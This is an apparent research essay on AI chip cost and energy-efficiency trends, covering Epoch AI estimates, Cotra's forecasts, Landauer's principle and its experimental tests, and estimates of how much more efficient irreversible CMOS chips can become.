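Epoch AI (2026, updated November) estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling about every 21 months. The estimate covers all AI chips bought in each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025. Over that period, performance rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per 2025 dollar. Those endpoints alone imply growth of about 40% a year, so the rate depends on how one fits the curve.

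The number of bit-operations is the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each. An H100, at 10¹⁵ FP16 operations per second and $30,000, provides 5.3 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar, close to Epoch AI's figure for early 2023. A chip that runs twice as fast only because its numbers are half as long scores no higher on this measure. Most of the 49% is therefore improvement at a given precision. It came from more powerful chips rather than cheaper ones, since the price of a top chip has risen steeply.

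Much of the progress in NVIDIA's advertised ratings comes from shorter numbers. The Rubin GPU's FP4 rating is 35 times the H100's FP16 speed. At FP16, Rubin is only four times as fast as an H100, and the other factor of almost nine comes from moving to FP4. Using a quarter as many bits would by itself explain a factor of four. The remaining factor of about two arises because Rubin's designers favoured short numbers, and a count of bit-operations could still include it.

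Older studies mostly kept numerical precision fixed. Epoch AI collected prices and 32-bit speeds for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and found that the speed per dollar of the best ones rose about tenfold per decade. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also uses 32-bit speed, which makes chips from different years comparable but leaves out the formats that today's chips use most. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) goes back to the 1940s.

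The table converts these trends and forecasts to the same units.

| Trend or forecast | Precision | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s to about 2015 (AI Impacts) | Mixed | 35% | 2.3 years |
| 25 years to about 2015 (AI Impacts) | Mixed | 78% | 1.2 years |
| Last 6–8 of those years (AI Impacts) | Mostly 32-bit | 15–26% | 3.0–4.8 years |
| Best GPUs, 2006–2021 (Epoch AI) | 32-bit | 26% | 3.0 years |
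| AI chips bought, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | Adjusted for bits | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Cotra's forecast from 2025 | Falling | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Superforecasters, 2024–2050 | Not specified | 18% | 4.1 years |

The choice of period changes the rate severalfold. A forecaster writing in 2015 could have used data from the same page to defend any doubling time from 1.2 to 4.8 years. The latest rate is faster than Cotra's, but it covers less than three years, when NVIDIA and its competitors had more money to spend on chip design than ever before.

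In *AI 2027*, the stock of computation grows 2.25-fold a year, which is 1.5 × 1.5. If chips improved by 49% a year, they would supply about half of that growth, and spending on chips would have to grow by about 50% a year to supply the rest.

FLOP per dollar also misses some of the progress. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* (2026) listed an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The agent estimate accounts for memory and the links between chips, which often limit a running model more than arithmetic does. The price users pay to reach a given benchmark score has fallen even faster, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). Better algorithms and competition contribute to that decline, so it is weak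 evidence of hardware progress.

### How Cotra's price forecast has fared

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, used an analysis by John Crox to compare Cotra's assumptions with later data. Her forecasts of spending and FLOP per dollar were close, but her forecast of algorithmic progress was far too low, at 30% a year instead of about 200%. Effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, while she and Tom Davidson, who later extended her model, had expected about 3.6-fold.

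Cotra's forecast was closer on the growth rate than on the price level. Her original forecast for 2025 was 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. In 2022 she raised it to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, for three reasons that Hadshar lists. The A100 was 2 to 3 times better value than the V100, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and training runs had begun to use about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Together these changes justify an increase by a factor of between 6 and 14. She raised the forecast by a factor of 9.5, equal to about eight years of progress at her forecast growth rate, entirely by changing the starting point.

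Cotra's revised figure of 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar was close to correct. Epoch AI's average for the end of 2025 works out to about 9 × 10¹⁰ FP16 operations per second per dollar. Ignoring electricity and inflation, a chip that runs at half its peak speed for three to five years would therefore perform between 4 × 10¹⁸ and 7 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. The revised figure is just below that range, and her 2020 figure is at least ten times too low.

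This test covers only two of her 20 halvings, all of them on silicon, and it provides no evidence about a ceiling 50 years away. The blogger Nostalgebraist had objected that the whole model amounted to an assumption that Moore's law would continue. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) Astral Codex Ten replies that AI now seems likely to reach human level before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption didn't matter much. That is a reasonable defence of the model's dates, but the long-run price of computation remains as uncertain as before.

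### Does the trend already include new substrates?

Cotra defended the long trend on the grounds that it had continued through several kinds of hardware. *Transformative AI and Compute* reproduces a chart of the trend that runs from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to silicon integrated circuits. Whenever one technology reached its limits, another replaced it. On this view, extending the trend for 50 years already assumes that new kinds of hardware will arrive, so adding further gains for reversible or optical computers would count the same improvement twice.

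By contrast, limits that forecasters build from separate components, such as Cotra's 144-fold improvement and Epoch AI's limit for GPUs, include only silicon, so a successful new substrate would add to them.

Whether a trend includes changes of substrate depends on the years it covers. Integrated circuits have dominated for about 50 years, so the changes in the chart all happened before the late 1970s. AI researchers have since switched from CPUs to GPUs, but both are irreversible silicon chips, so the 49% annual improvement since 2023 includes no change of substrate. Anyone who extends that rate to 2070 assumes either that silicon can improve that much or that a successor will arrive in time to sustain it.

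The longer record is better evidence but still weak, because it contains just four changes of technology and whoever draws such a chart picks the machines that succeeded. AI Impacts warned that forecasts based on the trend would fail if prices left their long-run path, which "must presumably happen eventually". The slowdown after about 2008 shows that prices can fall more slowly for years without a new substrate restoring the earlier pace.

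A slowdown makes it easier for a successor to enter the market, as the slowdown in CPUs did for specialised chips. If GPUs stop improving, a rival will keep its lead for longer and need fewer sales to pay for its development. That gives companies a reason to develop a new substrate, but doesn't ensure that one will work.

The dispute makes little difference for the next decade or so, because the silicon improvements Cotra lists are enough to sustain her trend until about 2040. After that, the value of a new substrate depends heavily on the starting forecast. If reversible computers eventually made computation 1,000 times cheaper than the best silicon on her list, the total improvement since 2020 would be 144,000-fold, still below her ceiling of a million-fold.

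## Why does erasing a bit cost energy?

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693. This minimum is called the Landauer limit. His argument rests on the second law of thermodynamics, by which the total entropy of a closed system doesn't fall on average. Entropy roughly measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in, given what is known about it.

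### From two states to one

Physicists often picture a one-bit memory as a small particle in one of two valleys, or wells, with a barrier between them. A particle in the left well means 0 and one in the right well means 1. The particle's surroundings, such as water, are at temperature T and constantly jostle it.

Erasing the bit means putting the particle in the left well using the same procedure, whichever well it started in. A procedure that first checked the bit would copy it, and the copy would have to be erased later.

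If a memory has several possible states with probabilities p, its entropy is

S = −k Σ p ln p

Before the erasure, the particle is equally likely to be in either well, so the memory's entropy is k ln 2. Afterwards the particle is certainly in the left well, so the entropy is zero. By the second law, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least the k ln 2 that the memory lost. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2. The two wells are equally deep, so the memory has the same energy before and after, and all of this heat comes from the work a machine does in pushing the particle.

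At 300 K, about room temperature, kT ln 2 is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. A colder memory releases less heat per erasure, but cooling it doesn't reduce the total energy used by a computer in a warm room, because even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy as the colder memory saves.

*Fundamental Energy Limits and Reversible Computing Revisited* (Frank, 2017) explains the same result from the laws that govern individual particles. Those laws never turn two different states into one. If 0 and 1 both become 0 in the memory, the difference between them must persist as slightly different motions of the surrounding molecules. Nobody can track those motions, so for practical purposes the difference has become heat.

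### Biased bits and imperfect resets

Landauer's figure applies to a random bit. Frank gives a general rule that the minimum heat equals T times the drop in entropy. If a bit is 0 90% of the time, its entropy is only 0.33k, and resetting it must release at least 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a little under half of the Landauer limit. If the bit is always 0, there is nothing to erase and the minimum is zero. An AND gate with random inputs loses about 1.2 bits of information, so it must release at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules if no other part of the machine keeps the inputs.

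A device doesn't get this reduction automatically. *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time parallelizable computing* (Konopik, Korten and colleagues, 2023) points out that a memory whose reset procedure is optimal for random bits releases the full kT ln 2 for biased bits too.

A reset that sometimes fails also has a lower minimum energy, because some uncertainty about the bit remains afterwards. *Beating the Landauer's limit by trading energy with uncertainty* (Gammaitoni, 2011) calculates that a reset which fails 20% of the time needs only about a quarter of the Landauer limit. Ordinary digital logic needs error rates so low that the saving would be negligible.

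### Two kinds of reversibility

A logically reversible operation loses no information, while a thermodynamically reversible process leaves the total entropy of the system and its surroundings unchanged. The physicist David Wolpert complains in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that popular accounts of Landauer's principle constantly confuse the two.

Erasing a random bit is logically irreversible, but a machine that does it slowly enough can get arbitrarily close to thermodynamic reversibility. The memory loses k ln 2 of entropy and the surroundings gain k ln 2, so the total stays the same. Running the procedure backwards would draw kT ln 2 of heat from the surroundings and return it as work, but it would leave a random bit in the memory, not the original one. A CMOS NOT gate, by contrast, is logically reversible but thermodynamically irreversible.

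Possibly being able to recover the heat matters less in a computer, because a bit there is usually calculated from other bits, some of which are still in memory. Resetting it as if it were random discards its relationship to those bits, which increases the total entropy.

### Measuring the heat of one bit

For about fifty years nobody could test Landauer's principle directly, because 10⁻²¹ joules is far too little heat to measure with a thermometer. Physicists eventually tested it by tracking a particle's movements and calculating the work and heat from the forces on it.

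Antoine Bérut's team published the first direct test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives the details. The team trapped a glass bead two micrometres wide in water, using a laser that jumped between two positions 10,000 times a second to create two wells. At high laser power, the barrier between the wells was more than 8 kT. The team lowered it to about 2.2 kT over one second, then moved the container so that the water dragged the bead towards the left well with a steadily growing force. They then stopped the drag and raised the barrier again.

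They repeated this a few hundred times for each setting, with equal numbers of beads starting on the left and right. Slower resets released less heat, and the average approached 0.72 kT as the duration increased, close to the 0.69 kT that Landauer predicted. Beads that had to change wells released more heat than those already in the left one. In some runs, random collisions with water molecules helped move the bead, and it absorbed heat instead of releasing it, so the limit applies only to the average.

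The main weakness of the test was that no more than about 95% of beads ended up in the correct well, because some escaped while the barrier was still rising. The team averaged over the successful runs only, which is an approximation. In the slowest setting, only about 80% of runs succeeded, and those averaged 0.59 kT, below the limit for a full reset. The average over all runs in that setting was 0.26 kT, still above the theoretical minimum of 0.19 kT for such an unreliable reset.

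Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, solved the problem of escaping particles. A camera followed a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres wide, and a computer applied voltages every hundredth of a second to push it as if it were in a landscape with two wells. They could give this virtual landscape almost any shape, and chose a barrier of 13 kT between the wells. In a control experiment, they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but never tilted the landscape, so the particle was equally likely to end up in either well.

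Neither of these memories resembles a computer's. In *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits*, Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2016) used magnets less than 100 nanometres wide, each of which stores a bit as the direction of its magnetisation. One magnetic field removed the barrier between the two directions, and a second pushed the magnets into the 1 state. They bounced a laser off about 10,000 magnets at a time to record how the magnetisation changed with the fields, and calculated the energy loss from these measurements.

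| Experiment | Average energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Landauer's prediction for a reset | 0.69 kT |
| Bérut and colleagues, bead, extrapolated to very slow resets | 0.72 kT |
| Jun and colleagues, particle, extrapolated to very slow resets | 0.71 ± 0.03 kT |
| Jun and colleagues, control without a reset | 0.05 ± 0.03 kT |
| Hong and colleagues, magnets, runs at 300–400 K | 1.0 ± 0.22 kT |
| Hong and colleagues, magnets, five trials at 300 K | 1.45 ± 0.35 kT |

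The particle experiment is the strongest evidence here, because the control shows that the energy goes into the reset and not into moving the barrier. The magnet results are less precise. Hong and colleagues describe them as within two standard deviations of the limit, but their own room-temperature figures are slightly more than two above it. They attribute the excess mainly to magnets misaligned by about one degree. Their figures also exclude the energy used by the electromagnets that produced the fields. This is fair in a test of physics, but an estimate of a computer's energy use would have to include it.

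*Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (Aimet, Tajik and colleagues, 2024) tested a generalised form of the principle using two parallel clouds of rubidium atoms, cooled until they behaved as quantum fields. The researchers suddenly cut the link between the clouds, treated one stretch of them as the memory and the rest as its surroundings, and followed both for up to 65 milliseconds. The memory's entropy, the energy flowing into the surroundings and the correlations between the two changed as quantum theory predicted, which supports the generalised principle. The experiment didn't test the minimum heat for erasing a bit, because it erased none.

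### Is the proof circular?

Landauer's principle is also the standard answer to a much older puzzle. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that operates a tiny door between two chambers of gas, letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other. This would create a temperature difference without work, violating the second law of thermodynamics. In 1982 Charles Bennett argued that the demon could in principle observe the molecules without dissipating energy, but would eventually have to erase its record of them, and the heat from erasing it would cancel whatever the demon had gained.

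The philosopher John Norton considers this circular. He and John Earman argued in the late 1990s that assuming the second law covers both the demon and its memory already rules the demon out, so Landauer's principle isn't needed. Otherwise, Landauer's principle needs a proof that doesn't rely on the second law, as the derivation given earlier does.

In *Eaters of the Lotus* (2005), Norton added that the usual proofs are incomplete. A particle that holds an unknown bit is always in one well or the other, and its thermodynamic entropy is the same in both. On his account, the k ln 2 at the start of the derivation measures our ignorance of the bit, not a property of the memory. Thermodynamic entropy rises when the machine lowers the barrier and the particle spreads over both wells, and heat is released when the machine squeezes the particle back into one. Norton accepts that this kind of erasure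 releases kT ln 2 of heat, but he says no one has shown that every method of erasure must include the spreading.

In *Notes on Landauer's principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2003), Bennett had replied to the earlier criticism. He conceded that the principle is, in a sense, a restatement of the second law of thermodynamics. But he thought it still had explanatory value because it identifies erasing information, rather than acquiring or processing it, as the step that unavoidably dissipates energy.

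The charge of circularity matters little for computer hardware, because an engineer estimating a chip's maximum efficiency can assume the second law. The charge of incompleteness would matter more, because a method of erasure without the spreading step might release less heat. But releasing less heat would require an exception to the second law, and nobody has found one. An engine with a single molecule, which physicists have built in the laboratory, can turn up to kT ln 2 of heat into work each time it records one random bit. If it could erase that record without using energy, it would be a perpetual motion machine, running forever on the heat of the room.

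The experiments can't settle the argument, because Norton's account predicts the same results. In the control run by Jun and colleagues, the particle spread over both wells but nothing squeezed it back, so the work should be close to zero on his account too.

Stochastic thermodynamics, the physics of small systems far from equilibrium, has made the question more precise. Wolpert credits Landauer's generation with sound intuition but calls their work "informal, imprecise, slightly mistaken", because physicists then only had tools for systems in equilibrium. The newer theory defines heat and work for each individual run, then derives a bound on their average, given how often each input occurs. This partly answers Norton's complaint, since the probabilities can now describe how often 0s and 1s actually arrive in the memory, regardless of what anyone knows about a particular bit.

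In this theory, the total energy is kT times the drop in entropy, with entropy measured in units of k, plus any extra loss because the process isn't thermodynamically reversible. The theory also allows tests that don't rely on very slow resets. Bérut and colleagues used the Jarzynski equality, which averages the work across runs and gives the most weight to runs that took little work. The result was close to kT ln 2 for nearly every duration they tried. Frank calls Landauer's principle a rigorous theorem. It is one, given the assumptions of statistical physics, but no one has met Norton's demand for a proof that doesn't presuppose the second law.

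### A barrier is not heat

A memory also has to keep its bit until it is needed. The jostling that helps with a reset can also knock a particle over the barrier before then. The chance that a particle has enough thermal energy to cross a barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT). For example, the bead in the laser trap jumped between wells about every 10 seconds when the barrier was 2.2 kT, but only about every 3,000 seconds when it was 8 kT.

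If a designer can accept one error in R opportunities, the barrier must therefore be about kT ln R. One error in 10¹⁵ requires about 35 kT, which is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules at room temperature, or 50 times the Landauer limit. Even that may be too little, because a chip with 100 billion transistors that each had a billion opportunities a second to fail would make 100,000 errors a second. Reducing this to one error a year would take about 63 kT. Each further tenfold reduction in the error rate adds only 2.3 kT.

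The barrier's height is the energy that separates the two states, but a machine doesn't have to turn that energy into heat. With the same 13 kT barrier, moving the particle in the virtual landscape took an average of 0.71 kT of work with a reset and 0.05 kT without one. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a similar result for an electrical circuit, in which moving charge through a resistor without erasing information released much less than kT ln 2 of heat.

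Every time a bit returns to 0, a CMOS chip drains the node's charge and loses the energy that kept the 1 distinct from a 0. Gammaitoni notes that estimates of a minimum switching energy usually assume that all of this barrier energy is lost. The practical minimum for a conventional chip is therefore tens of kT per operation, not 0.69 kT, even before counting wires. An adiabatic circuit with the same barrier could release far less heat.

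The rule is less well established than Landauer's principle. Frank calls it "informal conventional wisdom" and says nobody has proved it in a general form. He has simulated circuits in which values fluctuate chaotically and only their long-term average carries the answer, and suggests that these might work with signal energies below the thermal noise. Such a circuit would have to average its values for some time before anyone could read the result.

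### The price of speed

Reaching kT ln 2 takes infinitely long. Dragging a bead through water twice as fast requires twice the force over the same distance, so it releases twice as much heat through friction. For the best possible procedure, Konopik and colleagues write the energy of a reset that takes a time τ as

W = kT ln 2 + a/τ

where a is a constant that depends on the device. In Bérut's experiment a was about 8 kT-seconds, so a ten-second reset released about 1.5 kT.

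The lowest measured value of this constant that Konopik and colleagues know of is 1.1 × 10⁻²⁹ joule-seconds, for magnets made of single molecules at about 1 K. A device with that constant at room temperature could perform a billion resets a second, using about five times the Landauer limit for each. For Intel's Xeon Phi, a processor with 60 cores, they estimate 10⁻²⁰ joule-seconds, about a billion times as much. They divide the chip's energy per bit operation by its clock frequency, which assumes that the whole loss would shrink as the chip slowed down. This assumption makes the chip look more efficient at low speeds than it is, because an ordinary CMOS circuit at a fixed voltage loses the same CV² in each cycle however slowly it runs. Slowing the clock alone would therefore not bring the loss close to kT ln 2.

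Quantum mechanics sets a separate limit on speed. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* combines this limit with Landauer's and estimates very roughly that an operation with an energy of kT ln 2 takes at least h/(4kT ln 2), where h is Planck's constant. At room temperature that is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, or about 1/17,000 of one tick of a one-gigahertz clock, so friction and resistance matter at speeds far below this limit.

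Because of the a/τ term, a parallel machine can use less energy than a serial one to finish the same task in the same time. Suppose a task needs a million bit operations within one second, and a is 2.3 kT-seconds, the estimate for the Xeon Phi. A single serial processor has a millionth of a second for each operation and uses about 2.3 million kT on each. A million processors that do one operation each can take the whole second and use only about 3 kT per operation. When the a/τ term accounts for most of the energy use, a hundredfold increase in power lets an ideal parallel machine solve problems a hundred times as large in the same time, but a serial machine can solve problems only ten times as large.

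Real parallel machines save less than this because some steps have to wait for others, and processors spend energy on sharing data and collecting results. Konopik and colleagues find that parallel machines still save energy on large problems as long as the number of these extra operations grows more slowly than the number of processors to the power of 1.5. Their formula leaves out the price of the processors, and replacing one fast processor with a million slow ones would be very expensive. GPUs are a milder version of the same trade, with more arithmetic units and a slower clock than a CPU.

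## How much more efficient can irreversible chips become?

An ordinary chip loses a node's signal energy every time the node returns to 0, so it uses far more than the Landauer limit for each bit, however well engineers build it. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2023 that engineers might be able to reduce this loss enough to make conventional chips about 200 times as energy-efficient as an H100. Other estimates of the remaining improvement range from 2 times to 3 million times, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about what stays fixed.

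The model adds up the energy lost in transistors and in wires:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the heat from switching one transistor, and N is the number of transistors that switch for one operation. Each switch also charges one wire of length L, with capacitance C per unit length, to the supply voltage V. The operation is FP4 arithmetic because the goal is an upper limit on efficiency, and short numbers take the least energy. The model leaves out the energy for storing bits, which is small. It also leaves out the brief short circuit while a gate switches, which would change the result by a factor of 1.5 at most.

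### Transistors

To estimate Q, Ho and colleagues start from the Landauer limit and add a margin for reliability. Earlier studies put the minimum between about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per switch, and Ho and colleagues raise the upper end to 10⁻¹⁸. The low end is only about 7 kT, and a barrier of that height would fail about once in 1,400 opportunities, which is far too often for digital logic. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules or 42 kT, is much more realistic because it corresponds to one error in about 10¹⁸ opportunities.

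The estimate of N starts with a published circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers. Its 16 AND gates need 6 transistors each, its 8 full adders (which add three bits) need 28 each, and its 4 half adders (which add two) need 12 each. The total is 368, reduced to 300 because designers can save some transistors by merging parts. Typically only about 10% of a chip's transistors switch in a given clock cycle, so the minimum is about 30 switches per operation.

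Real chips also need transistors to control the arithmetic. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles a second, or 148,000 transistors for each FP16 operation it completes per cycle. Ho and colleagues guess that at least a third of these serve FP16 arithmetic. A bare 16-bit multiplier would need about 4,800, so the overhead is roughly tenfold. They therefore set the maximum for N at 3,000, assuming that all 300 transistors switch and that the overhead multiplies them by ten.

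Together, these ranges give between 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation. If only transistors lost energy, the limit would be between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J.

### Wires

Earlier estimates of the limit mostly ignored wires. Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, but thinner wires have about the same capacitance per centimetre, and the total length of wire on a chip has grown to kilometres. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 measurement in which wires accounted for roughly half of a microprocessor's switching energy, and they think the share has grown since.

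| Quantity | Today | Range for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per centimetre | 2 picofarads | 0.2–2 picofarads |
| Wire length per switch | about 240 nanometres | 12.5–190 nanometres |
| Wires charged per FP4 operation | – | 30–3,000 |
| Supply voltage | 0.7 volts | 0.1–0.6 volts |

The low estimate for capacitance, which assumes a tenfold reduction, is optimistic. Silicon dioxide, the standard insulator between wires, has a dielectric constant of about 4, and a vacuum has a constant of 1, so better insulation can reduce capacitance by a factor of 4 at most. The rest of the reduction would have to come from thinner wires, which carry signals more slowly, or from wider spacing, which makes the chip larger. Industry roadmaps published between 2007 and 2022 show no improvement on 2 picofarads.

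Ho and colleagues work out today's wire length from the H100's power. If all 700 watts go into charging wires at 1 volt and a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, each switching transistor charges about 240 nanometres of wire. That is five times the gate pitch, the 48-nanometre distance between neighbouring transistor gates. (At 0.7 volts, their figure elsewhere for present chips, the length would be about 490 nanometres.) They assume that the wire length will stay at five times the gate pitch as the pitch shrinks to between 38 and 2.5 nanometres.

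A given percentage cut in voltage saves more energy than the same cut in any other factor, because the energy depends on the square of the voltage. In theory a transistor can work at 0.036 volts, but at that voltage it conducts only about four times as much current when it is on as when it is off. Circuit studies found the lowest energy per operation at about 0.2 volts, while another group argued that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts. The low end of the range, 0.1 volts, is below both figures.

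The paper gives the resulting limit for wires as 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J. Multiplying the paper's own ranges, however, gives 7.5 × 10⁻²⁰ to 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, and therefore a limit of 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. The printed upper end is ten times too low, probably because of a misprint, since the paper uses roughly 10¹⁹ when discussing leakage. The error shouldn't affect the final result, which is calculated from the individual quantities, not these end points.

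### Why the model leaves out leakage

A transistor lets a small current through even when it is off. Older, flat transistors could waste a lot of power this way. If each leaked 10 billionths of an ampere, 80 billion of them running at 0.65 volts would waste 520 watts, most of an H100's power. FinFETs leak far less. Ho and colleagues cite a measurement that implies a loss of about a hundredth of a watt for the whole chip, and they expect future transistors to leak even less. They estimate that a chip close to the efficiency limit would lose hundreds or thousands of times as much energy through switching as through leakage.

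Leaving out leakage is probably the model's weakest simplification, because it conflicts with the low voltages that the model allows. A transistor that runs on 0.1 volts has to turn on at a lower voltage, and in an ideal transistor, leakage increases tenfold for every 0.06 volts that designers lower this threshold. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring leakage is safe only while supply voltages stay high enough. The most optimistic results in their range are therefore doubtful.

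### About 200 times an H100

To combine the ranges, Ho and colleagues ran a simulation that drew random values for each quantity, uniformly on a logarithmic scale, and allowed for unknown correlations between the quantities. The results had a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule and a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction.

A rough check by hand gives a similar answer. With every quantity in the middle of its range, switching a transistor takes 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules and charging its wire takes 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹. An operation of 300 switches therefore takes about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, which gives 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. The simulation gives about half as many because the two losses are rarely equal in a random draw, and the larger one makes up most of the total.

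The circuitry for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so an FP16 operation should take 16 times as much energy as an FP4 operation. That puts the limit at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation in either direction gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times. In their summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues give a 50% chance that improvement will stop before about 200-fold.

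They also cite an estimate that the energy efficiency of computers has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000. At that rate, a 207-fold improvement on the H100 would take about 21 years, until the early 2040s.

The ranges are matters of judgement, and the paper describes itself as a first attempt. It also counts only the short wires around the arithmetic units and leaves out off-chip memory. Fetching one bit from off-chip memory today takes as much energy as about 1,500 FP16 operations would at the limit.

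### An estimate 25,000 times higher

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give a much higher figure in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a note from the research organisation Forethought. They start from the Landauer limit, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An FP8 operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses 8 bits. They round this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps and get 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. This leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement (6.5 orders of magnitude) over today's roughly 10¹³ FLOP/J.

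Ho and colleagues' limit is about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J at FP8, so the two estimates differ by a factor of about 25,000. The table breaks down this factor, using the middle of each range in the chip model.

| Source of the difference | Davidson and colleagues | Ho and colleagues | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per erasure or switch | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules | 60 |
| Erasures or switches per FP8 operation | 10 | 1,200 | 120 |
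| Wires, and averaging over uncertain values | Not included | Included | 3.5 |
| All together | | | about 25,000 |

A circuit that turns its whole energy barrier into heat needs the factor of 60 to work reliably, so better manufacturing can't reduce that factor much.

The factor of 120 comes more from a difference in what the two estimates count. Davidson and colleagues count only the information lost between the inputs and the output. An ordinary multiplier also produces hundreds of intermediate bits and overwrites them in later cycles. To lose only 10 bits per operation, a chip would have to undo nearly all of its intermediate steps instead of erasing their results, which means doing most of its arithmetic reversibly. The figure of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J is therefore a poor guide to what irreversible chips can reach, even though the note presents it as a limit for non-reversible computing.

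This isn't a strict physical limit for other machines either, because a machine that kept its inputs could in principle erase fewer than 8 bits per operation. Davidson and colleagues describe their work as a rough note and say that reversible computing could go further. For the current kind of chip, they use Ho and colleagues' 200-fold estimate.

### A factor of 2, or a factor of 10

The chip industry's own expectations are much lower. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024) is the latest full edition of a roadmap in which company and university specialists set out what mass production will need over the next 15 years. In the conference talk *Continued Efficiency Scaling of General Digital Compute via Reversible Computing*, Frank (2022) calculated from the 2022 edition that a logic gate's energy efficiency would only about double by 2037.

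The inputs that Ho and colleagues take from the same edition give nearly the same figure. The table compares the roadmap with the middle of their ranges and counts only the energy to charge one wire.

| Quantity | Today | Roadmap, 2037 | Gain | Middle of Ho and colleagues' range | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | 0.7 volts | 0.6 volts | 1.4 | 0.24 volts | 8 |
| Capacitance per centimetre | 2 picofarads | 2 picofarads | 1 | 0.63 picofarads | 3 |
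| Gate pitch | 48 nanometres | 38 nanometres | 1.3 | 10 nanometres | 5 |
| All together | | | 1.7 | | about 130 |

The roadmap and the model are compatible, because the roadmap describes what factories will probably produce by 2037 and the model describes what this kind of chip could ever achieve. But nobody has a manufacturing plan for a gate pitch of 10 nanometres. The Belgian research centre imec expects the gate pitch to shrink even less than the IEEE roadmap projects. According to Tom's Hardware, imec's 2026 roadmap keeps it at 42 nanometres for several generations and fits more transistors onto a chip by stacking them.

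Stacking increases the number of transistors but does little to reduce the energy each one uses. On the 2022 roadmap, a chip of a given size could do up to 14.6 times as much work by 2037, but it would need about eight times the power. Frank and Edwards (2023) point out in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* that a 700-watt GPU would then draw 5,600 watts. If the power stayed the same, the clock would have to slow to about a seventh of its speed.

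Frank and Edwards estimate that conventional chips can become only about ten times more efficient. They multiply the roadmap's factor of 2 by a further factor of about 4, after which thermal noise would begin to disturb the transistors. They give a range of 2 to 12, depending on how far engineers can lower the voltage. Each logic gate must also charge wires and the inputs of other gates, so it uses 30 to 40 times as much energy as its transistors alone would need. Frank and Edwards treat this overhead as fixed, while Ho and colleagues assume that it shrinks along with the wires.

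Frank has an interest in the answer because he now works for Vaire Computing, which develops reversible chips. The abstract of Frank and Edwards (2025), in *Industry perspective*, repeats the factor of 2 and says that the company believes its approach will "inevitably underpin the future digital computing industry". His interest matters less for the factor of 2, which comes from a roadmap written by others, than for the factor of 10, which depends on his own view of how much overhead a gate needs.

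Frank also appears to have been too pessimistic before. In his talk *Reversible Computing* (Frank, 2004), he suggested that the practical limit for irreversible chips might be only about one order of magnitude better than the technology of the time. By Frank and Edwards's figures, the minimum energy of a gate fell 200-fold between 1997 and 2022, an average factor of 1.24 a year. At that rate, it fell about 45-fold from 2004 to 2022. However, the two talks may not measure quite the same thing, and in 2004 Frank also gave a looser limit of two to four orders of magnitude, which the industry has not clearly passed.

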